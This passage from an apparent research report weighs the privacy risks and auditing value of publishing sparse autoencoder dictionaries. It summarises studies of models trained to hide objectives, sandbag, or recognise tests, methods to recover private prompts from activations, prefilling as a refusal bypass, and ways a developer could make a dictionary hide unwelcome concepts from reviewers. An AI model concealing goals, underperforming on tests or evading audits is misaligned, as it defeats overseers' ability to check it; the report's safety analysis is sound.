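The method uses activations from both models rather than a dictionary, and those activations leak more than a dictionary would. Dictionaries for both versions of a model might expose a weaker form of the same signal. Subtracting one version's decoder bias from the other's gives the activation difference mixed with any change in the features' average contributions. An outsider could look for labelled features whose decoder directions resemble the result of the subtraction. This is untested, and the signal might be faint because a bias averages over all positions in a text, while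 the traces were generally clearest near the beginning. The features might also absorb much of the difference. A company that had fine-tuned a model on one client's documents would have the most reason to test for this leak before publishing a dictionary for that model.

### The dictionary's weights

One way to test the weights is to measure how accurately the dictionary reconstructs a text's activations. If the dictionary has partly memorised its training text, reconstruction error should be lower on that text than on similar text it was not trained on. An outsider would need the model's activations for the text, either from open weights or from an interface that returns them. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

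A dictionary does not have enough room to store most of its training data. Frikha and colleagues trained one with 65,536 features on about a billion tokens. It holds 131,072 vectors, two per feature, while the training data supplied one activation vector per token, or about 7,600 for every vector in the dictionary. A dictionary could still memorise a small part of the data. Language models learn from far more text than they can store, yet they repeat some passages word for word.

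A dictionary is most likely to retain text that appeared many times in its training data. When McGrath and colleagues mapped their features by similarity, many of those for special formatting tokens and repeated parts of chats, such as the model's knowledge cutoff date, appeared as isolated points or small clusters. They suggested that special tokens often produce unusually large activations, which could separate their features from the rest, or that the dictionary and the model may both have memorised text that recurs in every chat. They did not test either explanation.

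A recurring knowledge cutoff date is harmless, but an email signature with a home phone number could also recur thousands of times in a company's messages. Removing duplicates from the dictionary's training text would reduce this risk, but it would not help if the model had memorised the signature from its own training data and the dictionary's training text still contained one copy.

Membership inference is difficult even with access to the whole model. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) explains that a single text leaves only a diluted signal in a model trained on a huge corpus. Near-duplicates add to the difficulty, because a text that was never in the training data may overlap heavily with one that was, and a reworded copy of a training text may contain the same private information without matching the original. An attack on a dictionary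 would face the same problems, and the dictionary would also lack some of the model's information.

The recent methods that look inside a model all use the model itself. *G-Drift MIA* (2026) makes a small, controlled change to the model based on its gradients and measures how far its internal features shift, which indicates whether the model had memorised a sample. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) studied membership tests that involve training the model further. Supervised fine-tuning changed the membership signal both in the information encoded inside the model and in how the model used that information to produce its output. With reinforcement learning, the change was mainly in how the model used the information. A dictionary trained on activations would be poorly suited to detecting that change in use.

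In strong membership attacks, the attacker often trains several comparison models, some with the text in question and some without it. An attacker could do the same with dictionaries, but the results vary so much between training runs that it would be hard to attribute a feature to a particular text. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that an SAE trained twice on the same model and data might learn different concepts, which fits the small overlap that Shabalin and Piotrowski found between two SAEs for the same block. Comparing reconstruction errors would partly avoid this problem, because it does not require the same features to reappear.

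Publishers may also be able to train dictionaries on much less text. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B trained on randomly selected text, with a hundredth as much data as the baseline, scored 0.756 on a test of whether single features can identify known concepts, compared with 0.805 for the baseline. A publisher could therefore use a small corpus that it had screened for personal data, with a modest loss of quality. However, each remaining text would make up a larger share of the training data, and it is unknown whether this would increase memorisation.

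### Activations and feature codes for particular inputs

Activations reveal far more than weights because they are computed directly from one person's text. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that different prompts almost surely give a transformer different internal states, and uses this to recover the exact prompts from those states.

The activation at the first position depends only on the first token. Someone with the model can try each token in the vocabulary until one reproduces the observed activation, then keep that token and repeat the search at each later position. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a ten-token prompt would take at most 1.5 million tries. The method requires the activation at every position in one layer. Recovering the whole prompt from the final position alone is possible in principle, but the paper leaves an efficient method to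 future work.

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, used optimisation to search for the text that matched GPT-2's last-layer activations. They recovered 66.9% of ten-token passages exactly, and 97.5% when they considered more candidates for each token. They concluded that these activations are as sensitive as the original text.

Neither method uses a dictionary, but either might be adapted to feature codes. An outsider with an open model and its published dictionary could encode each candidate token's activation and compare the result with the observed code. Codes leave out some information, but they have more than enough capacity to specify a prompt's tokens. In the Qwen dictionary described earlier, 100 of 131,072 features are active for each token, and which ones are active can carry up to about 1,175 bits. The actual amount is lower because features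 tend to occur together, but specifying one token from a vocabulary of 150,000 takes only about 17 bits. This attack seems to be untested.

The best evidence on sparse codes comes from images. *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference* (Hoefler, Mueller and Samek, 2026) examined systems in which a phone or other device runs the first layers of an image model and sends the activations to a server. To save bandwidth, the device can send only the largest entries. The researchers kept the largest 5%, separated their positions from their values, and trained a network to reconstruct the image from each part. The table gives the structural similarity (1 means identical) between the reconstruction and the original for two sets of photographs.

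| What the attacker received | TinyImageNet | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|
| The full activation | 0.559 | 0.561 |
| Largest 5%, positions and values | 0.435 | 0.420 |
| Positions only | 0.428 | 0.400 |
| Values moved to random positions | 0.145 | 0.216 |
| Random positions only | 0.142 | 0.214 |

The positions alone revealed almost as much as the positions and values together, and the values were nearly useless once moved. In a test on faces, reconstructions from the positions alone identified people far more often than chance.

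The equivalent for a dictionary would be a list of which features were active, without their strengths. Hoefler and colleagues' results are a good reason not to publish such a list on the assumption that it is anonymous. They are not direct evidence, however, because the researchers sparsified the activations of ResNet-18, an image model, and did not use dictionary codes or text.

The attack's success also depended heavily on the type of attacker. An attacker with only the model, who searched for an image that would produce the observed positions, did badly, with a similarity of 0.059 on TinyImageNet. The successful attacker trained on pairs of images and activations, and as few as 100 images were enough to beat the search. A developer that tested its codes only with the weaker attack could wrongly conclude that they were safe. Publishing a dictionary could add a real risk if outsiders obtained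 codes from private prompts to an open model, because the published encoder would let them make as many training pairs of texts and codes as they wanted.

Private inputs can also leak through a model's ordinary output. In *What do your logits know?*, a study from Apple, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed images to three models that process both pictures and text, and asked the models whether a particular object was present. They then trained simple classifiers called probes to detect other facts about the image from different parts of the model.

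In Qwen3-VL-8B, a probe on the residual stream identified with 94% accuracy whether an image contained a person, even though the question put to the model was about something else. A probe given only the output scores for "yes" and "no" was at chance, 50%. A probe given twice as many output scores as the model has layers reached 73%, and one given 13 times as many reached 92%. In a simulated interface that showed only the 20 highest scores, as some commercial ones do, accuracy fell to between 52% and 58%. For some other facts about the image, probes still did better than chance under this restriction, even when trained on only 100 queries.

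The Apple study, which did not involve a dictionary, tested what a model reveals about a user's input rather than about its training data. It is relevant mainly to how much risk a published dictionary adds, because an outsider who can see enough output scores may not need internal activations. Text prompts can also leak through output scores. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* used the probabilities of successive output tokens to raise the rate of exact recovery of hidden prompts from 17% to 60% in one test.

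Feature codes can expose the contents of a prompt when someone other than the user who wrote it receives them, for example in a shared research dataset or the logs of a hosted tool. Returning the codes to that user exposes nothing, since the user already knows the prompt. A developer that gives reviewers codes from real conversations should protect the codes as carefully as the conversations.

### Features for detecting and suppressing personal data

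If a dictionary has features for personal data, a defender could suppress those features and an attacker could amplify them. Frikha and colleagues tested the defence on two models they fine-tuned on the Enron emails. They gave each model 13,200 prompts asking for a named person's email address and counted how often it produced the right one. The table shows their results for Gemma 2 2B, with and without a dictionary. Accuracy is the average over three sets of general questions.

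| Method | Leaks with dictionary | Accuracy with dictionary | Leaks without | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 5.15% | 58.52% | 5.15% | 58.77% |
| Switching off the 2,000 most relevant features or neurons | 0.01% | 58.05% | 0.01% | 55.40% |
| Steering with a probe trained on the most relevant features or neurons | 0.0% | 58.19% | 0.03% | 58.07% |
| Steering with the average difference between texts with and without addresses | 0.0% | 56.60% | 0.0% | 57.25% |

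In tests by Frikha and colleagues, the dictionary helped a lot when they switched features off, made almost no difference when they steered with a probe, and did slightly worse than no dictionary when they steered with the average difference. These results are less clear-cut than their conclusion that the dictionary consistently gave a better balance of privacy and usefulness. They also trained the dictionary themselves, on 1% of the Pile, so the experiment does not test a published one.

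In *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) doubt that such features are specific to personal data. They fine-tuned three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters on invented medical notes that ended with a name, patient ID, phone number and email address. They then trained dictionaries at three layers of each model. For each of the 36 combinations of model, layer and kind of data, they looked for the feature whose suppression most reduced the probability of that data.

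Seventeen of the 36 cases looked successful when judged by probability alone. Lee and colleagues then applied a stricter test, which also required that suppressing the feature push the correct tokens down the model's ranking and have at least five times the effect of an equally large change in a random direction. Only one case passed, a feature for names in layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B. Suppressing it changed accuracy on three knowledge tests by at most one point, while suppression in two of the failed cases lowered the models' accuracy by 12 to 34 points.

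In many of the other cases, the selected feature did no better than random directions, or did worse. In one layer of Gemma 2 9B, all 20 randomly chosen features from the same dictionary suppressed names more strongly than the selected feature did. In three of the nine layers tested, the search returned the same feature for all four kinds of data. Lee and colleagues also tried choosing features by how often they were active just before the personal data. Of the 150 such features they examined in cases where the original text measurably affected the model's predictions, 146 had about the same effect as a random direction.

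These results weaken the case for dictionary features as a privacy defence, but they do not directly refute Frikha and colleagues, who counted the addresses the model produced and usually changed many features at once. However, their comparison had no random control, so some of the reduction could have come from disturbing the model. Both experiments also used models fine-tuned on the personal data, which should make memorisation stronger than for a name that appeared once in a pretraining corpus.

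An attacker might try to reverse the defence by amplifying these features so that the model reveals more. *Discovering Universal Activation Directions for PII Leakage in Language Models* (2026) found that an attacker can increase leakage without a dictionary. Its method, UniLeak, finds a single direction that makes a model produce more personal data across many prompts. It uses only the model's activations and text the model has generated, so the attacker needs no real personal data. Subtracting the direction reduces leakage and preserves the quality of the text. For an open-weight model, withholding the dictionary would therefore not prevent this kind of extraction. An attacker who started from dictionary features would first have to find ones that worked better than random directions.

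## Evidence that outside reviewers learn more with a dictionary

Published dictionaries have helped auditors find hidden behaviour in some experiments, but simpler methods have usually helped more. Dictionaries seem most useful to a reviewer who doesn't yet know what to look for. The absence of a feature from a dictionary is poor evidence that the model lacks the corresponding property, because the dictionary's training may have missed the feature or the publisher may have left it out.

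Just as the harms are judged by marginal risk, the benefit should be judged by what a reviewer learns from a dictionary beyond what they could learn from other methods with the same access.

### Checking one claim at four levels of access

Suppose a developer claims that its model "shows no sign of recognising that it is being tested". The claim matters because a model that could distinguish a safety test from ordinary use might behave well only during tests. The table shows what a reviewer could find out.

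| What the reviewer has | Possible evidence against the claim | Possible evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Feature pages alone | A feature labelled as responding to tests, which is only a reason to ask more questions | Almost none |
| Dictionary weights alone | None, though the reviewer can check whether the pages are complete | None |
| Dictionary and activations | Test-related features that are active during tests but not in ordinary use | Weak: no such feature is active |
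| Dictionary and model weights | The same, on the reviewer's own prompts, and a change in behaviour when the reviewer suppresses those features | Moderate: a wide search found nothing |

With only the feature pages, a reviewer could search the labels for words such as "test" or "exam". A match alone would mean little, since a model can represent the concept of an exam without recognising that it is being tested. The reviewer also couldn't tell whether the feature was active during the developer's tests.

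A reviewer who has the dictionary's weights could check whether the release includes a page for every feature. They could also look for features with unusually high thresholds, which would rarely become active. Without activations, the reviewer still can't tell what happened during a test.

With activations, the reviewer can test the claim by running the encoder on activations from the tests and from ordinary conversations, then comparing which features are active. A feature for artificial scenarios that is active only in the tests would count against the claim, although it might be responding to the wording of the test questions. If no such feature is active, the dictionary may not have one. If the developer supplies the activations, it also chooses which prompts they come from.

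A reviewer with the model's weights can write pairs of prompts that set the same task, once as an obvious test and once as a real request. They can then suppress the suspicious features, with random directions as a control, and see whether the model starts treating the two prompts alike. This experiment could convincingly refute a claim that the model behaves the same when it is being tested, but it could never fully confirm one, because the reviewer can only report that particular searches found nothing.

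At the last two levels, the reviewer also has alternatives to the dictionary. The simplest is a linear probe, a direction w fitted to labelled examples. It classifies an activation x by whether w · x + b is above zero, where b is a constant. A reviewer with activations from tests and from ordinary use could train a probe in minutes to tell the two apart. A reviewer with the weights could also fine-tune the model or train a new dictionary.

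### Audits of models with planted secrets

Researchers test auditing methods by training a secret into a model and asking auditors who don't know the secret to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well in training without doing what the designers intended. Three of the four human teams detected the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

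That result does not show how much a dictionary contributed. Marks and colleagues also introduced a method that needs no dictionary, in which the auditor has the model write the user's next message and looks for hints of the secret. The game also included no models without a secret, so it could not show how often the teams would have reported a secret that wasn't there.

Sheshadri and colleagues designed their benchmark to compare tools one at a time. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours, such as constant flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They also trained the models not to confess. An automated investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, chatted with each model, then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An attempt counted as a success if any guess was right, and the researchers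 repeated each combination of model and tool 16 times.

The dictionary tool used Goodfire's public dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers ran 50 general prompts through each model and collected the 50 strongest features at each token. Another language model then discarded the positions where the features had no common theme.

With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. That tool used a second language model to write many varied openings, which the audited model continued as plain text, outside the chat format. The dictionary gave little benefit on any type of model. On models with the stronger training against confessing, the tools that read or altered activations lowered the investigator's success rate by an average of 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

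The dictionary made a clear difference in one case. Some of the models had learned to be sceptical of proposals to regulate AI, but only when discussing specific legislation. On one version, the investigator found this in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the dictionary. Features for AI governance and criticism of government had prompted the investigator to ask about AI policy. Three other tools each led to 14 or 15 successes, and two of them did not need the model's activations.

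In another case, the investigator failed to use a good clue from the dictionary. The model tended to write code that worked only for the specific test cases in a problem. The dictionary showed features for competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable investigator might have followed the clue, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap between useful tools and successful audits may narrow as agents improve. The dictionary tool also used a fixed set of general prompts, which may never have triggered behaviours that appear only in particular contexts.

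In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) gave the auditor an easier task, because it knew what sort of secret to look for. The researchers trained models to use a secret while denying that they knew it. One kind of model gave hints about a secret word, another followed an encoded instruction, and a third answered as though it knew the user's gender. The auditor, a small language model, read a conversation, with or without extra information, and guessed the secret.

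A dictionary can produce hundreds of active features for a single conversation, so the researchers ranked them:

score(f) = mean activation of f × log(1/d)

Here d is how often the feature is active across a large collection of text. If two features have the same mean activation, one active on one token in 10,000 scores about 13 times as high as one active on half of all tokens. The ranking therefore favours unusual features and removes those that are active almost everywhere.

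Feature descriptions chosen this way generally helped the auditor guess more accurately than it could from the conversation alone. Descriptions from the models before their secret training mostly gave no improvement, so the useful information came from that training. But the auditor did better with a method that uses no dictionary and translates activations directly into the words they most resemble. It did best when the researchers wrote the start of the model's answer and let the model finish it, which gave success rates above 90% for two of the three kinds of secret.

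An earlier draft of the study overstated how well the methods that use activations worked, because the researchers had trained some of the models on the secret alone, which biased the activations towards it. When they later mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat data, these methods' advantage shrank. Minder and colleagues found the same effect when they diluted narrow fine-tuning data.

These results suggest that a developer of a closed model could help reviewers more by letting them write the start of the model's answer than by publishing a dictionary. Ordinary chat services don't usually allow this. It is also a known way around refusals, so allowing it would carry its own risk.

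### False alarms

An auditor must also avoid accusing innocent models, so *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included some. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test of ability. One team prepared five models. Two underperformed on some tests, and the other three had harmless but distracting quirks. A second team tried to identify which models were sandbagging. It classified one model correctly in the first phase, and two after the rules allowed it to train the models.

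The second team did not use dictionaries because training one for each model would have taken too much time and effort. A public dictionary would have saved most of that work for the two sandbagging models, since both came from Llama 3.3 70B.

After the game, when they knew the answers, the researchers applied Goodfire's public dictionary to those two models. Some of the most active features concerned programming errors, hedging and refusal, and these appeared more often than in the original Llama. In one of the models, a feature for acknowledging possible mistakes was more active on tests than in ordinary chats. However, that feature was not among the most active ones, and its strength corresponded only weakly to how much the model was underperforming. The researchers noticed it by comparing the model with its original version and with a version that had its full abilities restored, and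 the team in the game had neither of these versions.

The dictionary could also have misled them. In the original Llama, which was not sandbagging, the most active feature on the tests represented the assistant explaining why it could not fulfil an unethical request, even though the model had not refused anything. An auditor who saw that feature in an unfamiliar model might well have concluded that the model was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues were divided on whether dictionaries would have helped during the game.

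The same problem would affect the claim about recognising tests. A feature that activates during a safety test is suspicious only if it stays inactive on similar material outside the test, so an auditor needs such material for comparison.

### Features for misaligned personas

Dictionaries have been more successful at explaining model changes that researchers already know about. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts behaving badly in unrelated conversations. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* traced this in GPT-4o to a few features for undesirable personas, including toxic and sarcastic ones.

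Outsiders cannot repeat that analysis on GPT-4o because they do not have its weights. But a 2025 project found similar features in two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The researchers trained a dictionary with 131,072 features at each of several layers, using general text, chats and a small amount of text showing bad behaviour. They then fine-tuned each model on bad medical advice. They ran the original and fine-tuned versions on the same prompts and calculated the difference between their average activations just before they began to answer.

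Next, they ranked the features by how closely their decoder directions matched this difference and examined the top 200. They had a language model label these features, and steered with each one to see whether it changed the studied model's choices on 32 questions, each with an aligned and a misaligned answer. In each model they picked out ten features of particular interest, including ones for fictional villains, psychological manipulation and sarcasm. Removing these ten at a single layer greatly reduced misaligned answers but did not eliminate them, and the model remained coherent.

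The same features also strengthened, though less, after fine-tuning on good medical advice. A reviewer who saw only the increase could mistake a harmless model for a harmful one. The published results came from one fine-tuning run per model, but a quick check with three runs gave fairly similar sets of features.

The project also found that dictionaries trained only on general text revealed far fewer features related to misalignment than those whose training data included chats. Anyone who reviews a chat model with a dictionary for its base version, as most users of Qwen-Scope would have to, may therefore miss such features.

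Calculating the difference does not require a dictionary, and Minder and colleagues' agent could often identify the purpose of fine-tuning without one. The dictionary separated the difference into parts that the researchers could name, test and remove, so they could explain the misbehaviour rather than only detect it.

The researchers published their dictionaries, and Neuronpedia later added feature pages and a steering interface. Other people can therefore check the result, but they can also switch on the bad personas. This adds little danger, since anyone could produce the same behaviour by fine-tuning.

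### Comparisons with simple probes

The most influential negative result came from Google DeepMind, which had published some of the largest open dictionaries. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether a dictionary could help detect harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They trained their detectors on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from different sources, including jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Some test prompts looked harmless but were harmful, or the reverse.

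They expected the dictionary to do well on unfamiliar prompts. A detector that used only a few meaningful features should, they thought, be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training set. The results went the other way:

| Detector | Training prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on activations | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| One dictionary feature | Failed to fit them | Much worse than the probe |
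| About 20 dictionary features | Fitted them | Clearly worse than the probe |

Training the dictionary further on chats closed only about half of the gap. The researchers also trained a linear probe on the dictionary's reconstructions, and it did significantly worse on unfamiliar prompts than one trained on the original activations. The dictionary had therefore lost information about harmful intent that was present in the model. This is more worrying for a reviewer than a general loss of predictive accuracy, because safety reviews look for harmful intent.

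After this and several negative results from other groups, the Google DeepMind team lowered the priority of basic SAE research, though Google still published its Gemma 3 dictionaries later that year. Smith and colleagues still thought SAEs could help explore unexplained failures. SAEs had helped them spot accidental differences in their own data, such as prompts from one source that tended to end in brackets.

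Even that advantage may not be unique to dictionaries. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found that simple methods could also identify accidental patterns and poor-quality data. Dictionary-based probes sometimes performed better on individual datasets, but adding them to a collection of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the same researchers described how promising results for SAEs had repeatedly disappeared once they compared SAEs with a strong enough alternative.

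Probes have weaknesses too. In the sandbagging game, quirks such as frequent double negatives set off deception probes in innocent models. A probe also requires labelled examples, so it can only detect what someone has thought to look for. A reviewer checking the claim about recognising tests could easily collect such examples and would probably do better with a probe. A dictionary is more likely to reveal something nobody suspected, as it did with the AI regulation models, though the other tools in that comparison could do this too.

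### Small changes to a prompt

The exact wording of a prompt can strongly affect which features become active. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) tested this on public dictionaries for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3 8B. It measured overlap, the share of a text's most active features that remained among the most active after a change to the text.

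Replacing one word with a synonym reduced the overlap to between 66% and 73%. The individual features the researchers chose to track did not switch on or off, so it is safer for a reviewer to watch one well-chosen feature than to interpret the whole list.

Deliberate changes were much more effective. By searching for the single most damaging token, the researchers reduced the overlap to roughly 20% to 30%. They could switch off about 90% of the features they targeted, and in further tests they switched off features with very clear meanings on Neuronpedia.

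A linear probe on the model's activations could still detect, for example, whether the altered prompt was harmful, and its rate of missed cases rose by at most 4.5 percentage points. The weakness was therefore mainly in the dictionary rather than in the model. Li and colleagues read the features at one position after each short text, and a reviewer who checked every position might be harder to mislead. Still, a developer's test in which a feature stays inactive shows little unless the feature also stays inactive when someone else rewords the test.

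### How a developer could publish a flattering dictionary

A developer could publish a working dictionary that makes its model look better than it is. None of the studies above found a developer doing this, but ordinary choices about training and presentation could produce this effect without forgery. The table lists some of these choices and the check that would reveal each.

| Way to flatter the model | What would expose it | What the reviewer needs |
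|---|---|---|
| Train on text that rarely contains the unwelcome concept | A probe that finds the concept in the activations but not in the reconstructions | Activations |
| Train several dictionaries and publish the most favourable | A new dictionary trained by the reviewer | Model weights, or a very large number of activations |
| Omit a feature's page | A count of pages against features in the decoder | Dictionary weights |
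| Raise a feature's threshold so that it is rarely active | The feature's score before the threshold is applied | Dictionary weights and activations |
| Give a feature a bland label | New labels made from texts that activate the feature | Activations for the reviewer's own texts |
| Demonstrate the model on prompts that the feature misses | The same test in different words | Activations for the reviewer's own prompts |
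| Publish a dictionary that fits an older version of the model | Unusually high reconstruction error on the current version | Activations from the current version |

Outside reviewers would find it especially hard to tell from the release alone whether a developer had chosen among several dictionaries. Two SAEs that differ only in their random starting values can learn mostly different features, as the pair trained on one Gemma 3 4B block did. A developer could therefore train ten SAEs, publish one that happened to lack a clear feature for tests, and still describe its training method truthfully.

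A high quality score is weak evidence that a dictionary has found the concepts a model uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) built artificial data from features they had chosen, so they knew what a dictionary should find. Three of the four types of SAE they tested recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, even though they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. On real models, the researchers compared ordinary SAEs with versions whose directions or activity patterns they had restricted to random values. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained SAEs, and did about as well on two other common tests.

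The way a publisher averages its interpretability scores can also mislead. Smith and colleagues point out that the usual average gives every feature equal weight, however often it is active. Suppose that 95 of 100 features score 0.9 and the other five score 0.5. The average is 0.88. If those five account for half of all feature activity, the average weighted by activity is only 0.70, which better describes what a reviewer would see in a typical text.

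The first check in the table is the most useful for the claim about recognising tests. A dictionary splits each activation into a reconstruction and an error:

x = x̂ + e

The reviewer collects activations from tests and from ordinary tasks with closely matched wording, then trains one probe on the activations x, another on the dictionary's reconstructions x̂ and a third on the reconstruction errors e. If the probes on x and e can separate the two groups but the probe on x̂ cannot, the model's activations contain information that distinguishes tests from ordinary use, and the dictionary omits it. This would undermine any assurance based on the dictionary's features. The reviewer would need a steering experiment to prove that the model uses the information.

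Such a loss would not prove bad faith either. The dictionary that lost information about harmful intent came from researchers who wanted it to succeed. To judge whether an omission was deliberate, a reviewer could run the same comparison on neutral subjects, such as sport or cookery. If the dictionary preserved information about those subjects well and lost it only on the embarrassing one, the publisher would need to explain the difference.

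Most of these checks depend on activations that the reviewer can trust. Anyone can compute them for an open-weight model. For a closed model, a developer willing to publish a misleading dictionary could also supply selected or altered activations, so reviewers would need to choose the prompts themselves and have some assurance that the activations came from the deployed model.

A reviewer could also ask the developer for a copy of the model with a known secret trained into it, like the models in *AuditBench*, and use the published dictionary to look for that secret. If the reviewer finds no hint of it, then finding nothing suspicious in the real model is very weak evidence that there is nothing to find.

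## Forms of release tried so far and the case for each

The main releases so far differ according to whether the model's weights were already public. Google, Qwen and Goodfire let anyone download dictionaries for open-weight models. Anthropic and OpenAI published feature pages for two closed models, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, but withheld the dictionaries themselves. This division fits the evidence on risk fairly well, since a dictionary seems to add little to what an attacker can already do with an open model but could add more for a closed one. Developers have little experience with the forms of release that would best suit closed models.

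### Full release under a permissive licence

Google's second set of dictionaries, Gemma Scope 2, is the most open of these releases. McDougall and colleagues put the weights on Hugging Face in December 2025 under CC-BY-4.0, a licence that lets anyone copy, change and sell the material if they credit its source. The release covers five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It includes SAEs and transcoders for every layer of each model, as well as dictionaries that span several layers. Every dictionary comes in separate versions for the base and chat models.

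Google said it published its dictionaries to speed up outside research. When Lieberum and colleagues announced the first Gemma Scope in July 2024, they hoped it would help researchers build safeguards against hallucination and protect against deception or manipulation by autonomous AI agents. McDougall and colleagues were encouraged by the research that followed and wanted the second set to help people study more complex and potentially harmful behaviours, which can involve several layers of a model.

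Google's technical paper on the dictionaries lists suggested research projects, including detecting and fixing jailbreaks and finding new ones. Defenders need to find jailbreaks before they can fix them, but the paper does not discuss whether the dictionaries would also help attackers, or assess the risk of misuse more generally. Google may have looked into this internally.

The omission matters little for Gemma 3, because anyone can download the models. It would matter much more if a developer released the same kind of package for a closed model, because the package contains the parts that would reveal most about withheld weights, including transcoders, skip connections and repeat versions trained from different random starting values.

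Press coverage can make it hard to tell whether a dictionary describes an open or a closed model. InfoQ's *Google Releases Gemma Scope 2 to Deepen Understanding of LLM Behavior* (2026) opens by misidentifying the models as Gemini 3, Google's closed commercial family, although it later correctly refers to Gemma 3. A reader could easily conclude that Google had published a dictionary for a closed product. The article also mentions that Anthropic and OpenAI released similar tools for their own models, but it doesn't distinguish feature pages from downloadable weights.

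### Release with a ban on misuse

Qwen released its dictionaries in April 2026 with an explicit ban on misuse. It published their full tensors for every layer of seven models, in 14 sets that differ in width or in the number of active features. It did not release the in-house text it used to train the dictionaries. The Qwen team described the release as a foundation for research by the wider community and a practical tool for improving models.

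*Qwen-Scope* acknowledges that interpretability research "does not yet provide sufficient safeguards against misuse". In response, its terms forbid interfering with a model's capabilities for purposes other than scientific research, or producing and spreading harmful information, such as violent or discriminatory content. Anyone who breaks the terms automatically loses authorisation to use the dictionaries and bears the legal liability. The project's owner reserves the right to interpret the terms.

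A ban like this can deter a company that has a reputation and assets to lose. It might also give a hosting site grounds for removing a harmful tool built from the dictionaries. It does much less against an anonymous person who has downloaded the files, because Qwen would first have to discover the misuse.

The wording could also discourage legitimate users. Read literally, it forbids companies from steering a model for commercial reasons, yet *Qwen-Scope* promotes steering as a way to control a model's language and style. A safety reviewer who published harmful answers to show that a model was vulnerable might be accused of spreading harmful information. Qwen could reduce this uncertainty by listing safety testing and ordinary product development as permitted uses.

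### Filtered release with the rest on request

In December 2024, Goodfire first offered its Llama dictionaries through a hosted service called Ember, and it released their weights the following month. According to Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*, the release was meant to accelerate interpretability research, with possible uses in steering, classification and stronger safeguards against jailbreaks. It covered one layer of each model. The model card for the larger dictionary directs people to Ember for the feature labels. Goodfire released that dictionary under Meta's Llama 3.3 licence.

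Before the release, Goodfire removed features it considered harmful. McGrath's *Our Approach to Safety at Goodfire* lists the categories as harmful or dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviours. Safety researchers can request the removed features by email. Goodfire evaluates each request, but McGrath does not give the criteria.

McGrath and colleagues report that Goodfire removed about 3.5% of features for Llama 3.3 70B and 30% for Llama 3.1 8B. These figures include dead features, which never or almost never activate, so they do not show how many features Goodfire removed because they were harmful.

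Dead features could account for most of the 30%. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, and the share of dead features rose from about 2% in the smallest to 65% in the largest. Gao and colleagues reduced the share to 7% in their largest GPT-4 dictionary by changing the training method. The difference between Goodfire's two figures may therefore reflect how well each dictionary was trained rather than how much harmful content it represented.

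Filtering a dictionary by subject keeps graphic labels and examples out of public view and makes the most obvious features for harmful behaviour unavailable to casual users. The filtered dictionary can still be used to weaken a model's refusals, because many of the features that weaken them represent harmless concepts.

Removing features before release makes outside review harder, because those features may be the ones a safety investigation needs. OpenAI's researchers traced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o partly to features for toxic personas. If a publisher had filtered toxic features out of that dictionary, an outside reviewer might have missed the main explanation. *AuditBench* and the sandbagging game used Goodfire's public dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B, so neither study could have used any clue carried by a removed feature.

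A filtered dictionary also reconstructs activations less accurately on the removed subjects. A reviewer who doesn't know what was removed could mistake this for a general weakness of the dictionary or an attempt to hide something. A publisher could prevent this confusion by reporting separate counts of dead and harmful features, along with the reconstruction error before and after filtering.

### Feature pages without weights

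In May 2024, Anthropic published feature pages for Claude 3 Sonnet, its mid-sized model. The pages covered the version that customers were using at the time. Templeton and colleagues had trained dictionaries with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on activations from halfway through the model. Outsiders could look up features and read texts that activated them, but could not download the dictionaries.

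Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic also did not report the size of the model, left the units off some plots and used a simplified tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). They said the model was proprietary "for both safety and competitive reasons", but did not say which reason applied to which omission. Hiding a model's size mainly protects it from competitors, whereas either reason could justify withholding a decoder.

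A month later, OpenAI let people download dictionaries and code for GPT-2 small, but offered only a viewer for the GPT-4 features in the same release. OpenAI gave no reason in the announcement. The obvious explanation is that GPT-2's weights were already public and GPT-4's were not.

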